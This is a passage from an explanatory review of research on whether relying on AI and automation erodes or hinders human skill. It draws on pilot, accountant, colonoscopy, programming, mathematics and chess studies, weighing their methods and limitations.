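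Both results support Macnamara's prediction that the cognitive parts of a skill are the most vulnerable, but few of the experiments lasted long. In the 1998 analysis, half of the data came from gaps in practice of a week or less and only 2% from gaps of more than a year.

Extra practice when first learning a skill protects it less than teachers often assume. In *The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention*, Rohrer, Taylor and colleagues (2005) had 130 students learn which countries ten cities were in. Some tested themselves on the list 5 times and others 20 times, so most of the second group kept practising after getting everything right, which psychologists call overlearning. Among students tested a week later, those who had practised more remembered 70% of the countries and the others 31%. Among students tested after nine weeks, the figures were 24% and 17%, a difference that could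 be due to chance.

This warning applies to cramming, not to experts, who build up their knowledge over many years. Rohrer and colleagues note that mastery does seem to help people remember. Almost everyone knows the names of the months, and few people learned them by drilling the list in one sitting.

People also relearn a faded skill faster than they first learned it. Tatel describes an early study in which a researcher learned to type over five months of daily practice, then tested how fast he could relearn after 25 years without practice and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. In such studies, people usually could not match their old performance at first, but they regained it in less time than it had originally taken.

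The rates in these meta-analyses probably overstate the risk to a specialist who uses AI, because most of the people studied had only recently learned the skill. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a first aid and basic life support test two years after they first certified. People who keep working while a machine does part of the job are a closer comparison.

### Pilots in automated cockpits

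Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. The autopilot controls the aircraft, while a flight computer calculates its position and what it should do next. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues reported that pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills, but their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures and keeping track of their position, deteriorated significantly. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined whether the same pattern appeared in pilots who flew regularly but left much of the work to automation.

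In one study, 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew in a simulator. A second pilot carried out each pilot's instructions but gave no hints. On some flights the pilots used the automation, and on others they had to steer by hand or navigate with older radio beacons. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew with all the automation off to stay in practice, and none said this about navigating by beacon alone.

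The pilots could still fly well by hand. As they neared the airport without automatic guidance, they left their assigned course in only 1 of 48 cases. They missed their assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, but this difference could be due to chance. They had more trouble controlling their speed in the hurried moment when they had to break off a landing and climb away.

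The pilots did much worse at navigation. Fifteen of the 16 could tune in to a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one pilot made no navigation errors. The more serious mistakes happened when pilots failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

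Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warnings that alert pilots to a failed instrument. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed indicators failed, all but one pilot flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

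Pilots who reported more mind-wandering made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skill by following along while the computer navigates instead of letting their minds drift. With only 16 pilots, the correlation is uncertain, and daydreaming during the test may itself cause mistakes, even in pilots who have lost no skill.

A larger limitation is that the researchers had no measurements from before the pilots moved to automated cockpits. All 16 reported considerable early training in beacon navigation, so they could presumably do it once, but the study cannot show how well. Still, although they had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year, their weaknesses resembled those of Mengelkoch's pilots, who had stopped flying altogether. Regular flying does not seem to have protected the skills that pilots no longer used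 on the job.

### Accountants without their software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports something similar at a company that had stopped using an automated accounting system. According to Scientific American, the accountants had used the system, which was not AI, for more than a decade. Without it, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. The researchers attribute much of this loss to the automation.

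*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how people can lose skills they already have. As they rely more on automation, they become complacent. They pay less attention to their work, do less to maintain their competence and assess the output less carefully. The organisation becomes complacent too. In the case that UQ Business School describes, the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial but thought that complacency had caught his team off guard.

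The accounting study covered one company and had no comparison group, so we cannot tell from it how much other accountants would have forgotten over the same decade. The pilots and the accountants had also handed over whole tasks. AI that circles a suspicious spot on a screen might do less harm, because the doctor is still looking.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI itself erodes experts' skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' unaided performance before and after the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one precancerous growth called an adenoma. Higher rates are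 associated with better cancer prevention.

The centres introduced the software between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a trial. After that, it turned on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the doctors worked both with and without it. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, not screening ones, and left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

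In the roughly three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the roughly three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

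Other measures changed less clearly. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the change was not statistically significant. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06. The doctors found six cancers before the software arrived and eight afterwards.

The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about 20%, which is consistent with the main result, a 21% relative fall in the detection rate. The average is harder to estimate, though, because some patients have many adenomas. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could not rule out a rise or fall of nearly half in their detection. They also tend to be larger, so a doctor searching less well would probably miss small adenomas first.

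The decline varied by doctor and by centre. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, though the men's decline could be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the colonoscopies but accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The centre with the highest initial rate (39.7%) also had the largest fall (12.1 percentage points). Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. An unusually high rate is partly luck, so it is likely to be lower next time, with or without AI.

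### What else changed that winter

The patients in the second period were slightly younger (a median age of 59, compared with 62), which made adenomas less likely, but more of them were men (45%, compared with 38%), which made adenomas more likely. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they split age only into under 60 and 60 or over. They did not know why more than a third of the patients had a colonoscopy.

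On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, counting those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who had been waiting may have had less urgent problems and fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried if they were busier, although without screening their total workload could have stayed much the same.

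Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Doctors who hurry this step tend to miss more. Zhou adds that the overall unaided detection rate, 25.7%, was below the American target of 35%, so the results may not apply to American specialists.

Zhou also found it unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients who were examined without AI. If staff had booked riskier patients on AI days, doctors would have found fewer adenomas on the other days even if their skill had not declined. But moving patients between days could not change the detection rate for all days combined. That rate also fell, from 28.4% to 24.0%, even though the doctors had AI for more than half of the later colonoscopies. The way patients were booked therefore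 cannot explain the whole decline.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the responses to the study. A commentary in the same journal called the study the first real-world clinical evidence consistent with deskilling from AI. Critics objected to the differences between patients, the missing withdrawal times, the small number of doctors and the lack of a significant change in the other measures.

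The most serious problem may be that all four centres introduced the software, so there is no comparison centre to show how much detection would have changed that winter without it.

Budzyń and colleagues kept the two periods short because experienced doctors' skill was unlikely to change for other reasons in so little time. But the same reasoning makes it surprising that AI would erode so much of that skill in three months. Newly trained people who stop using a skill completely take about six months to lose half of their gains in accuracy.

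### A Japanese study that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, with 2,356 in each group.

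Okumura and colleagues classed doctors as high detectors if their adenoma detection rate had been at least 25% before the AI software was introduced, and the rest as low detectors. They tracked each group's performance with cumulative sum analysis, which keeps a running total of how far results are above or below a target, so that a lasting change in performance alters the slope of the plotted line. When working without AI, the high detectors improved over time and the low detectors showed no significant change. The researchers concluded that unaided detection had not declined.

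The two studies conflict most directly over doctors who were already good at finding adenomas. In Poland, detection rates fell most at the centres where they were initially highest, while in Japan the doctors with high detection rates improved.

An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the Japanese results the first robust evidence that long-term use of detection software does not deskill doctors. It also noted that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the software on the research team. It said the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but this is hard to reconcile with the Polish article, in which every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

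The Japanese study matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Like the Polish study, it did not match earlier patients to later ones, the groups that a test of lost skill has to compare. The doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, so the study cannot show how much they would have improved over the three years if they had never used AI.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) notes that, in the Japanese data, detection rates for larger adenomas and invasive cancers were significantly higher without AI than with it. Henry and East suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, the adenoma detection rate would be a poor measure of skill, because a doctor could raise it by finding tiny adenomas while missing more of the dangerous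 growths.

*Reply to Henry and East*, by Okumura's group, gives the numbers behind some of these rates. Doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas (those with the most abnormal cells) without AI and 72 with it. The two groups had the same number of patients, so this difference is very small. The reply also gives the rates as 4.6% and 3.0%, but these do not seem to be shares of patients, because 4.6% of 2,356 patients would be 108, not 79. They may be shares of all the growths the doctors found.

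The difference in invasive cancers, 31 without AI and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss. But these cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and Okumura's group argues that software designed to help with small, subtle growths would make little difference to finding them. The group thinks it more likely that the patients differed in ways the matching missed. If so, the result would not be evidence against the software, but the same hidden differences could have affected the study's other results.

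### Lost skill, less attention or different patients

There are three main explanations for the Polish decline, and more than one could be true. The doctors may have lost skill, they may have paid less attention when the AI was off, or their patients and working conditions may have changed.

Lack of practice explains the figures poorly, because the doctors had not stopped practising. They did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies without AI in the first period and 648 in the second, and the 648 excludes any unaided ones among the first 100 at each centre. Neither figure includes screening colonoscopies, so their total unaided practice may have fallen by more. The doctors could also have picked up a bad habit on AI days, such as waiting for the software to mark something, and kept it on other days. Such a habit might reduce their performance faster than lack of practice would.

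Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and were "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used polyp detection software, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. These experiments make their explanation plausible, but they tested people who had or expected the software, not people who knew it was off.

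The results from the AI days suggest that patients or working conditions had changed. In a randomised trial, the same software had raised the detection rate by about a fifth. If nothing else had changed, doctors whose unaided rate was 28.4% before the software arrived should have reached about 34% with it. They reached only 25.3%, although the drop from 28.4% could be due to chance.

Something seems to have lowered the doctors' detection of adenomas both with and without the AI. If they had only paid less attention when it was off, their results with it should have been normal. Patients with fewer adenomas or a rush of extra work could have lowered detection in both cases. So could a general loss of skill, because the software can mark only the growths that a doctor brings into view.

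This argument is weaker if the software helps less in routine practice than in trials. A three-month trial of a different device at Zhou's hospital found no significant benefit; the detection rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI because using it had already worsened the doctors' unaided performance, the trials' baseline. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used AI before.

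A change in patients or workload probably explains a good part of the Polish decline. This makes the study weak evidence that experts lose skill, but not a reason to assume their skill is safe. The rest of the decline could come from lost skill or lost attention. Missed adenomas harm patients either way, but the remedies differ. More practice can restore a skill, though it may do little for a doctor who can still find adenomas but has stopped looking hard.

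Researchers could separate these explanations by having doctors search recorded colonoscopies with known adenomas, once before they start using the software and again later. Everyone would see the same patients, and doctors who knew that researchers were scoring them would probably pay attention. The test would leave out how well they handle the camera, so researchers would also need results from real colonoscopies. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

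| Evidence | Lost skill | Less attention without AI | Different patients or workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on the recordings | Fall | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Detection at similar centres that never had AI | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls there too |
| Unaided detection after a centre removes AI for good | Recovers gradually with practice | Probably recovers quickly | Does not depend on the removal |
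| Doctors who use AI more | Decline more over time | May decline early, then level off | Decline no more than others |

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and another without it. The researchers want to measure the effect that carries over from one period to the next, which is a nuisance in most crossover trials. They would therefore need to compare the unaided results of doctors who had already used AI with those of doctors who had not.

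### A mathematical model of the decline

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, used the Polish result in a mathematical model of how people lose capability when they delegate work to AI. In the model, *H* is a person's capability, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of tasks she delegates. Her capability changes at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

The first term represents learning, which depends on the share of tasks she still does herself, 1 − *D*, and slows as she nears full capability. α sets the speed of learning, and ε is a small constant that allows someone with no capability to start learning again. The last term, β*HD*, represents forgetting, where β is the forgetting rate. Forgetting is faster when she delegates more.

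In a second equation, people delegate more when AI is more capable than they are. In simulations, human capability collapses to a low level once AI reaches about 0.85 on the same scale, because people get worse as they delegate and then delegate still more.

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate for colonoscopy from the Polish decline alone. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative loss of 21%, over what they took to be 12 weeks. Their formula, β = −ln(1 − loss) ÷ time, gives −ln(0.79) ÷ 12, or about 0.02 per week. This rate reproduces the 21% loss only because they calculated it from that loss. A formula with one adjustable number can always fit one observation, and they acknowledge that such an estimate has "zero degrees of freedom".

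The fit cannot show what caused the decline, because the formula would give the same forgetting rate if the doctors were as skilled as ever and their patients had fewer adenomas. It also leaves out the colonoscopies the doctors still did without AI. For aviation, Park and colleagues treat a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of capability over about 20 years, assuming that nearly all the pilots could once do the task. Casner and colleagues, who found failure rates of about this size, had no earlier test that could confirm this assumption.

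Park and colleagues had more data for school mathematics. They fitted the model to 102 average scores from 15 countries in the international PISA tests, using internet adoption to measure delegation. The fit was close, but they acknowledge that it does not show that technology caused scores to fall. They also describe the collapse threshold as a hypothesis that follows from the model. To test the model properly, researchers would need to fix the forgetting rate in advance and use it to predict new results, such as how quickly doctors' detection rates recover after a hospital switches its AI off.

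## Whether learners fail to gain skill when AI helps them

A beginner who relies on AI may never build the skill that an experienced colleague risks losing. This hindered skill acquisition, sometimes called never-skilling, is harder to notice than skill decay because nothing gets worse. The Polish doctors had an earlier detection rate to compare with the later one, but a trainee radiologist who has always read mammograms with AI marks has no such baseline. Her unaided performance may improve every year and still end up well below the level she would have reached without the AI, a level nobody can observe directly.

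An experienced doctor whose skill has faded through relying on AI should regain some of it fairly quickly if she loses the AI, because relearning is faster than learning for the first time. A doctor who never had the skill needs the original training, probably at a stage of her career when no employer expects to provide it.

Whether AI hinders people from gaining a skill is in one way easier to study. Researchers can recruit people who know nothing about a subject, give AI to a randomly chosen half, and test everyone without it afterwards. Random assignment should make the two groups similar apart from their access to AI, which was not true of the patient groups in the colonoscopy studies.

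### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. None had used Trio before, though more than half had been programming for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request.

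Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, that covered Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors. The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67% (p = 0.01). The AI group was not significantly faster on the tasks, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant. But everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second.

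The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, and Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers with AI ran into fewer errors during the tasks. Their median was one, compared with three for programmers without AI. Some of these errors appear only when a programmer misunderstands Trio and, for example, starts an operation but never waits for its result. To fix them, she has to work out the concept that the quiz tested. In Ericsson's terms, the errors were feedback, so programmers with AI got less feedback.

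The programmers without AI rated their own learning higher, and some people in the AI group commented afterwards that they had felt "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people into six patterns of use:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
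| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers who had no AI. The 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%.

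The programmers chose how to use the AI, so these comparisons are not randomised and don't show that it does no harm to people who ask it for explanations. Someone who wants to know why the code works may be more curious or more able, and might have scored well with any tool or none. The best-scoring pattern also includes only two people.

Working faster could make up for learning less from each task. The four who had the AI write everything took 19.5 minutes and the group without AI took about 23, so the four could do roughly 18% more tasks in the same time. But their quiz scores were 42% lower, so the extra tasks probably wouldn't make up the difference.

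The programmers had little reason to learn Trio. They received a flat $150, the researchers told them to work as fast as they could, and they did not need it for their jobs. They also took the quiz straight away, so it does not show how much either group would have remembered a month later. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Shen did the research in a fellowship there, so commercial bias would more likely have favoured the opposite result.

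### A tutor that withholds the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the kind of help matters by assigning it at random to nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students in Turkey. Knowledge at Wharton describes three groups. One practised with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

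According to Stanford SCALE's research summary *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students did 48% better in practice with GPT Base, and 127% better with GPT Tutor, than students without AI. When the researchers took the AI away, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than students who had never had it. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the GPT Base group had used the chatbot as a "crutch", and that GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented the harm.

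Students with the tutor more than doubled their practice performance, but the tutor's main benefit on the later test was to avoid a loss. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tools were successful. Soderstrom and Bjork described this gap between performance and learning, and here it was very large.

Unlike the chatbot, the tutor withheld answers and drew on what teachers knew. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences, but it does show that students who practice with AI do not necessarily do worse afterwards.

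### Chess students with a help button

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a chess experiment that isolated the effect of being able to see the answer. They recruited 216 chess club members with at least a year of training, about half of them aged 18 or younger, according to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. The members trained at home for 12 weeks, in addition to their usual coaching, and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

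According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, students played against a chess program set to their level. When a position contained an important opportunity, an alert told them that there was an optimal move but not what it was. After they moved, the program either confirmed that they had found it or showed them the move and explained why it mattered. Both groups received these alerts and explanations, but one group also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted.

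The students without the button improved by 64% and those with it by 30%, Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. In the training games, the students with the button, who could use it to look up the best move, played better at first, but those without it had caught up by the end. Tests some weeks after the training still showed a gap, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*.

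Students with the button asked for about five moves a game in the first week and 11 by the twelfth. Help with positions that were hard but within the student's reach reduced learning, while help with very easy positions, or with those far beyond the student's ability, made little difference. This result is less certain than the overall difference between the groups, because the groups were randomised but students chose when to press the button.

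This is the closest test of Ericsson's account among the trials of AI and learning. Both groups trained under most of his conditions: opponents of suitable difficulty, a focus on important positions, immediate feedback and 12 weeks of repetition. But the button removed the learner's own effort by letting a student see the answer before committing to one. The serious players Ericsson described choose a move before looking at the master's, whereas a student who reveals the move first cannot find out what she would have overlooked. Ericsson's theory predicts that she will learn less, and that the loss will be greatest at the edge of her ability.

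Chess also suits the theory because players' skill is easy to measure and club members train to improve, unlike programmers whom researchers paid to learn a library they may never use. Strictly speaking, though, the training was purposeful practice rather than deliberate practice, because a program chose the positions and no teacher had diagnosed each student's weaknesses.

The button also led students to practise less. Those who had it played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made the training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this drop would have reduced the gain from 64% to about 49%. The actual gain was 30%. By this rough calculation, playing fewer games accounts for less than half of the difference, and the students must also have learned less from each game.

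Strong players overused the button as much as weaker ones did. The button reduced learning less for students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the experiment, but it still reduced it. When asked what they would choose for future training, 40% of the students with the button chose no tips, the most common choice.

Both groups in the experiment had AI, so it does not show that AI is worse for chess students than no AI. Glessmer notes that both groups learned more than club members who did not join the training. But those members were not randomly assigned, and they also missed 12 weeks of extra practice.

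### Giving up sooner

If AI makes people less willing to struggle with a problem, they may practise less even without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three online experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked through a series of problems, with or without a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem without penalty.

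| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do fractions. But people with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had AI. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to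 chance.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. Again, people had chosen how to use the AI. The 37 who said they had not used it solved 89%, while the group without access to AI solved 77%. Both had done all the earlier problems by themselves, so AI use cannot explain the difference between them. The people who declined the help were probably more able or more determined to begin with, although all the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start. The same self-selection could account for much of the difference between Shen and Tamkin's patterns.

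Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels like more effort than before. Another explanation is that the participants had no reason to try. Glessmer points out that they earned about $3 however well they did, and says she would not have felt motivated either if someone had encouraged her to use AI and then suddenly taken it away.

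The participants had also learned fractions long before the study. A session of about 15 minutes followed immediately by a test is better evidence of people's willingness to work without AI than of their ability to learn a skill, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might disappear within hours. The chess students' shortfall in games played is better evidence that AI reduces practice, because it built up over 12 weeks among people who wanted to improve.

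### Undergraduates who learned more with AI

One of the most carefully supervised trials found the opposite of Shen and Tamkin's result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half could use any generative AI and had a ChatGPT account open. The other half could use the web but not AI, and staff watched both groups. Everyone then took a short test without help.

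Students without AI got 56.3% of the answers right, and students who were allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher, a gain of 0.27 standard deviations (p = 0.034). About a week later, without any help, they were still 5.1 points ahead. The essays they wrote that day were also clearer and more relevant to the question than the other group's. AI access led to more cheating on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most a modest share of the gain.

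The students had the same GPT-4o model as Shen and Tamkin's programmers, so the quality of the AI cannot explain why the students learned more with it and the programmers learned less. The two groups' goals may have mattered. The students knew that a test was coming and that each correct answer would earn them a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes, while the programmers were told to finish quickly.

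The AI also took over different parts of the work in the two trials. Students who could use it spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information. The test covered facts and mechanisms, which they could learn by reading, so the AI gave them more time for the reading they needed. The programmers needed to write and repair code, which their assistant did for them. This explanation fits both results, but neither trial was designed to test it.

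Contractor and Reyes classed 49% of the AI users as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, and 32% as having it do the work. The first group kept its gains on the test a week later. The second group handed in better essays with the AI but lost that advantage without it. Students with higher grades also tended to gain more, which suggests that AI may most help people who already know enough to question it.

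In *ChatGPT as Cognitive Crutch*, Barcaui (2025) had students learn about AI and machine learning with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Liu and colleagues describe the result as a lasting decline in performance among the students who had used ChatGPT. But law students at the University of Minnesota who used AI early in a project benefited even after they lost access to it, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.

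Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments on AI and learning. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The Turkish students who used the plain chatbot had lost 0.19, enough to move an average student down to about the 42nd percentile. Many of the gains came from AI that coached learners, while many of the losses came from AI that could do the practice for them. Because the tools differed so much, the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular one, but it shows that AI doesn't always reduce learning.

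### From short trials to years of training

Most of these trials lasted about an hour, while a professional may train for five years or more. Suppose a trainee using AI learned three-quarters as much from each case as she would without it, which is roughly the ratio between the two groups' scores in Shen and Tamkin's quiz. She would need a third more cases to reach the same level, so a five-year training programme would take six years and eight months.

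The real loss could be smaller for several reasons. A programmer who fails to understand Trio at first may have to learn it later, when her code breaks. Trainees have supervisors who notice gaps, and they have more reason to learn than study participants paid a flat fee. People also improve more slowly as they near their best, so a trainee who has fallen behind may partly catch up.

The effect could also be larger. The chess students more than doubled their use of the button in 12 weeks, so people in a one-hour trial may rely on AI less than they would later. Skills also often build on one another, so a trainee who misses an early one may struggle with later ones. AI tools have changed too. Shen and Tamkin tested a chatbot that people had to question, and they expect people to do and learn even less with agents, which can complete a whole task from one instruction.

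The best evidence from a profession comes from a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms, by the economist David Autor and colleagues at Google. Junior lawyers wrote better drafts with AI and gained more from it than senior ones. At the end, everyone reviewed a patent without AI. Juniors who had used AI during the trial did no better on average than juniors who had not, although seniors who had used it did better than other seniors. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that the AI-trained juniors' scores were more often either good or poor, which the researchers took to mean that AI had sped up learning for some and replaced it for others.

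That is a reasonable guess, but only 24 juniors took the final test, and only seven of them had worked without AI (Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, 2026). With so small a comparison group, the trial could have missed a sizeable gain or loss. Google also paid for the experiment and supplied the tool. In *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor warns young professionals to beware of "the illusion of competence". That illusion could arise here because the juniors' drafts improved while their average unaided performance did not.

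Researchers studying changes over years have to do without random assignment. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick repairs. After ChatGPT came out, ordinary users who showed these signs one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain. Users who also took part in elite contests that prohibit AI showed no clear difference. Among recent entrants who reached the university contest, those who shifted more towards this style of practice tended to have higher team scores, though that result was borderline (p = 0.055).

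Yao suggests that the contests select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. But he measures AI use indirectly, and a user who picks easy problems will also solve more of them at the first attempt and learn little from them, with or without AI. The 6% loss is much smaller than the losses in the chess or programming trials, but a poor measure of AI use would hide part of any real effect.

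In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) examined ten years of school and college mathematics records from the learning software ALEKS, some 3.2 million interactions. They conclude that generative AI has reduced the time students spend on problems and how much they learn. Students were also affected by a pandemic and many other changes during those years, so records like these are better evidence that a decline happened than of what caused it.

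Together, the trials make it likely that people learn less when AI gives them the answers to problems they need to practise. Randomised experiments in school mathematics and chess support this, and Ericsson's account explains it. The size of the effect over a whole course of professional training is unknown. It probably depends more on how trainees use AI, and on what their supervisors ask of them, than on whether they have access to it.

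### What medical educators fear

Many medical educators worry that trainee doctors are at risk, as do Natali and colleagues and the physicians in the American Medical Association's survey. In 2026, Yuhe Ke and colleagues published an article in *Nature Medicine* on what they called "AI-induced never-skilling".

These are the opinions of people who know medical training well, but a survey of doctors' worries doesn't measure trainees' skill, and the trials with programmers, schoolchildren and chess players included no trainee doctors. The surgical residents who lost operating time to robots show that technology can take practice away from trainees, but those robots gave no advice.

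The chess experiment gives the educators' argument some support. A resident who sees the AI's diagnosis before forming her own is in much the same position as a student who reveals the best move. Some differences should protect her, because a supervisor can insist on hearing her own diagnosis first, and she knows that she will one day be responsible for patients. But she is also busier than the student, and an AI that is usually right can save her time on every case.

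A hospital network could test whether AI assistance keeps learners from gaining skill. It could randomly assign new radiology residents to see the AI's marks either as soon as an image opens or only after writing down their own findings. Every six months, all the residents would read the same set of old mammograms without AI. After two or three years, the difference between the groups would show how much less residents had learned by seeing the marks first. A third group that trained without AI would show whether the marks harmed learning even when residents saw them second.

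## AI assistance that provides practice

The fourth premise of the argument about AI is that nothing replaces the practice it takes away, but AI itself could provide that practice. The Turkish students whose tutor gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm done by the plain chatbot. To replace lost practice, though, a tool would have to improve people's ability to work without it, not just avoid harming that ability.

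### What a tool can supply

AI does best on two of Ericsson's conditions, immediate feedback and repetition. For example, one tutor for simulated brain surgery assesses a trainee five times a second, which is closer monitoring than a human teacher could give every trainee. It alerts her when she has strayed too far from expert technique for more than a second, and she can remove the same tumour as often as she likes.

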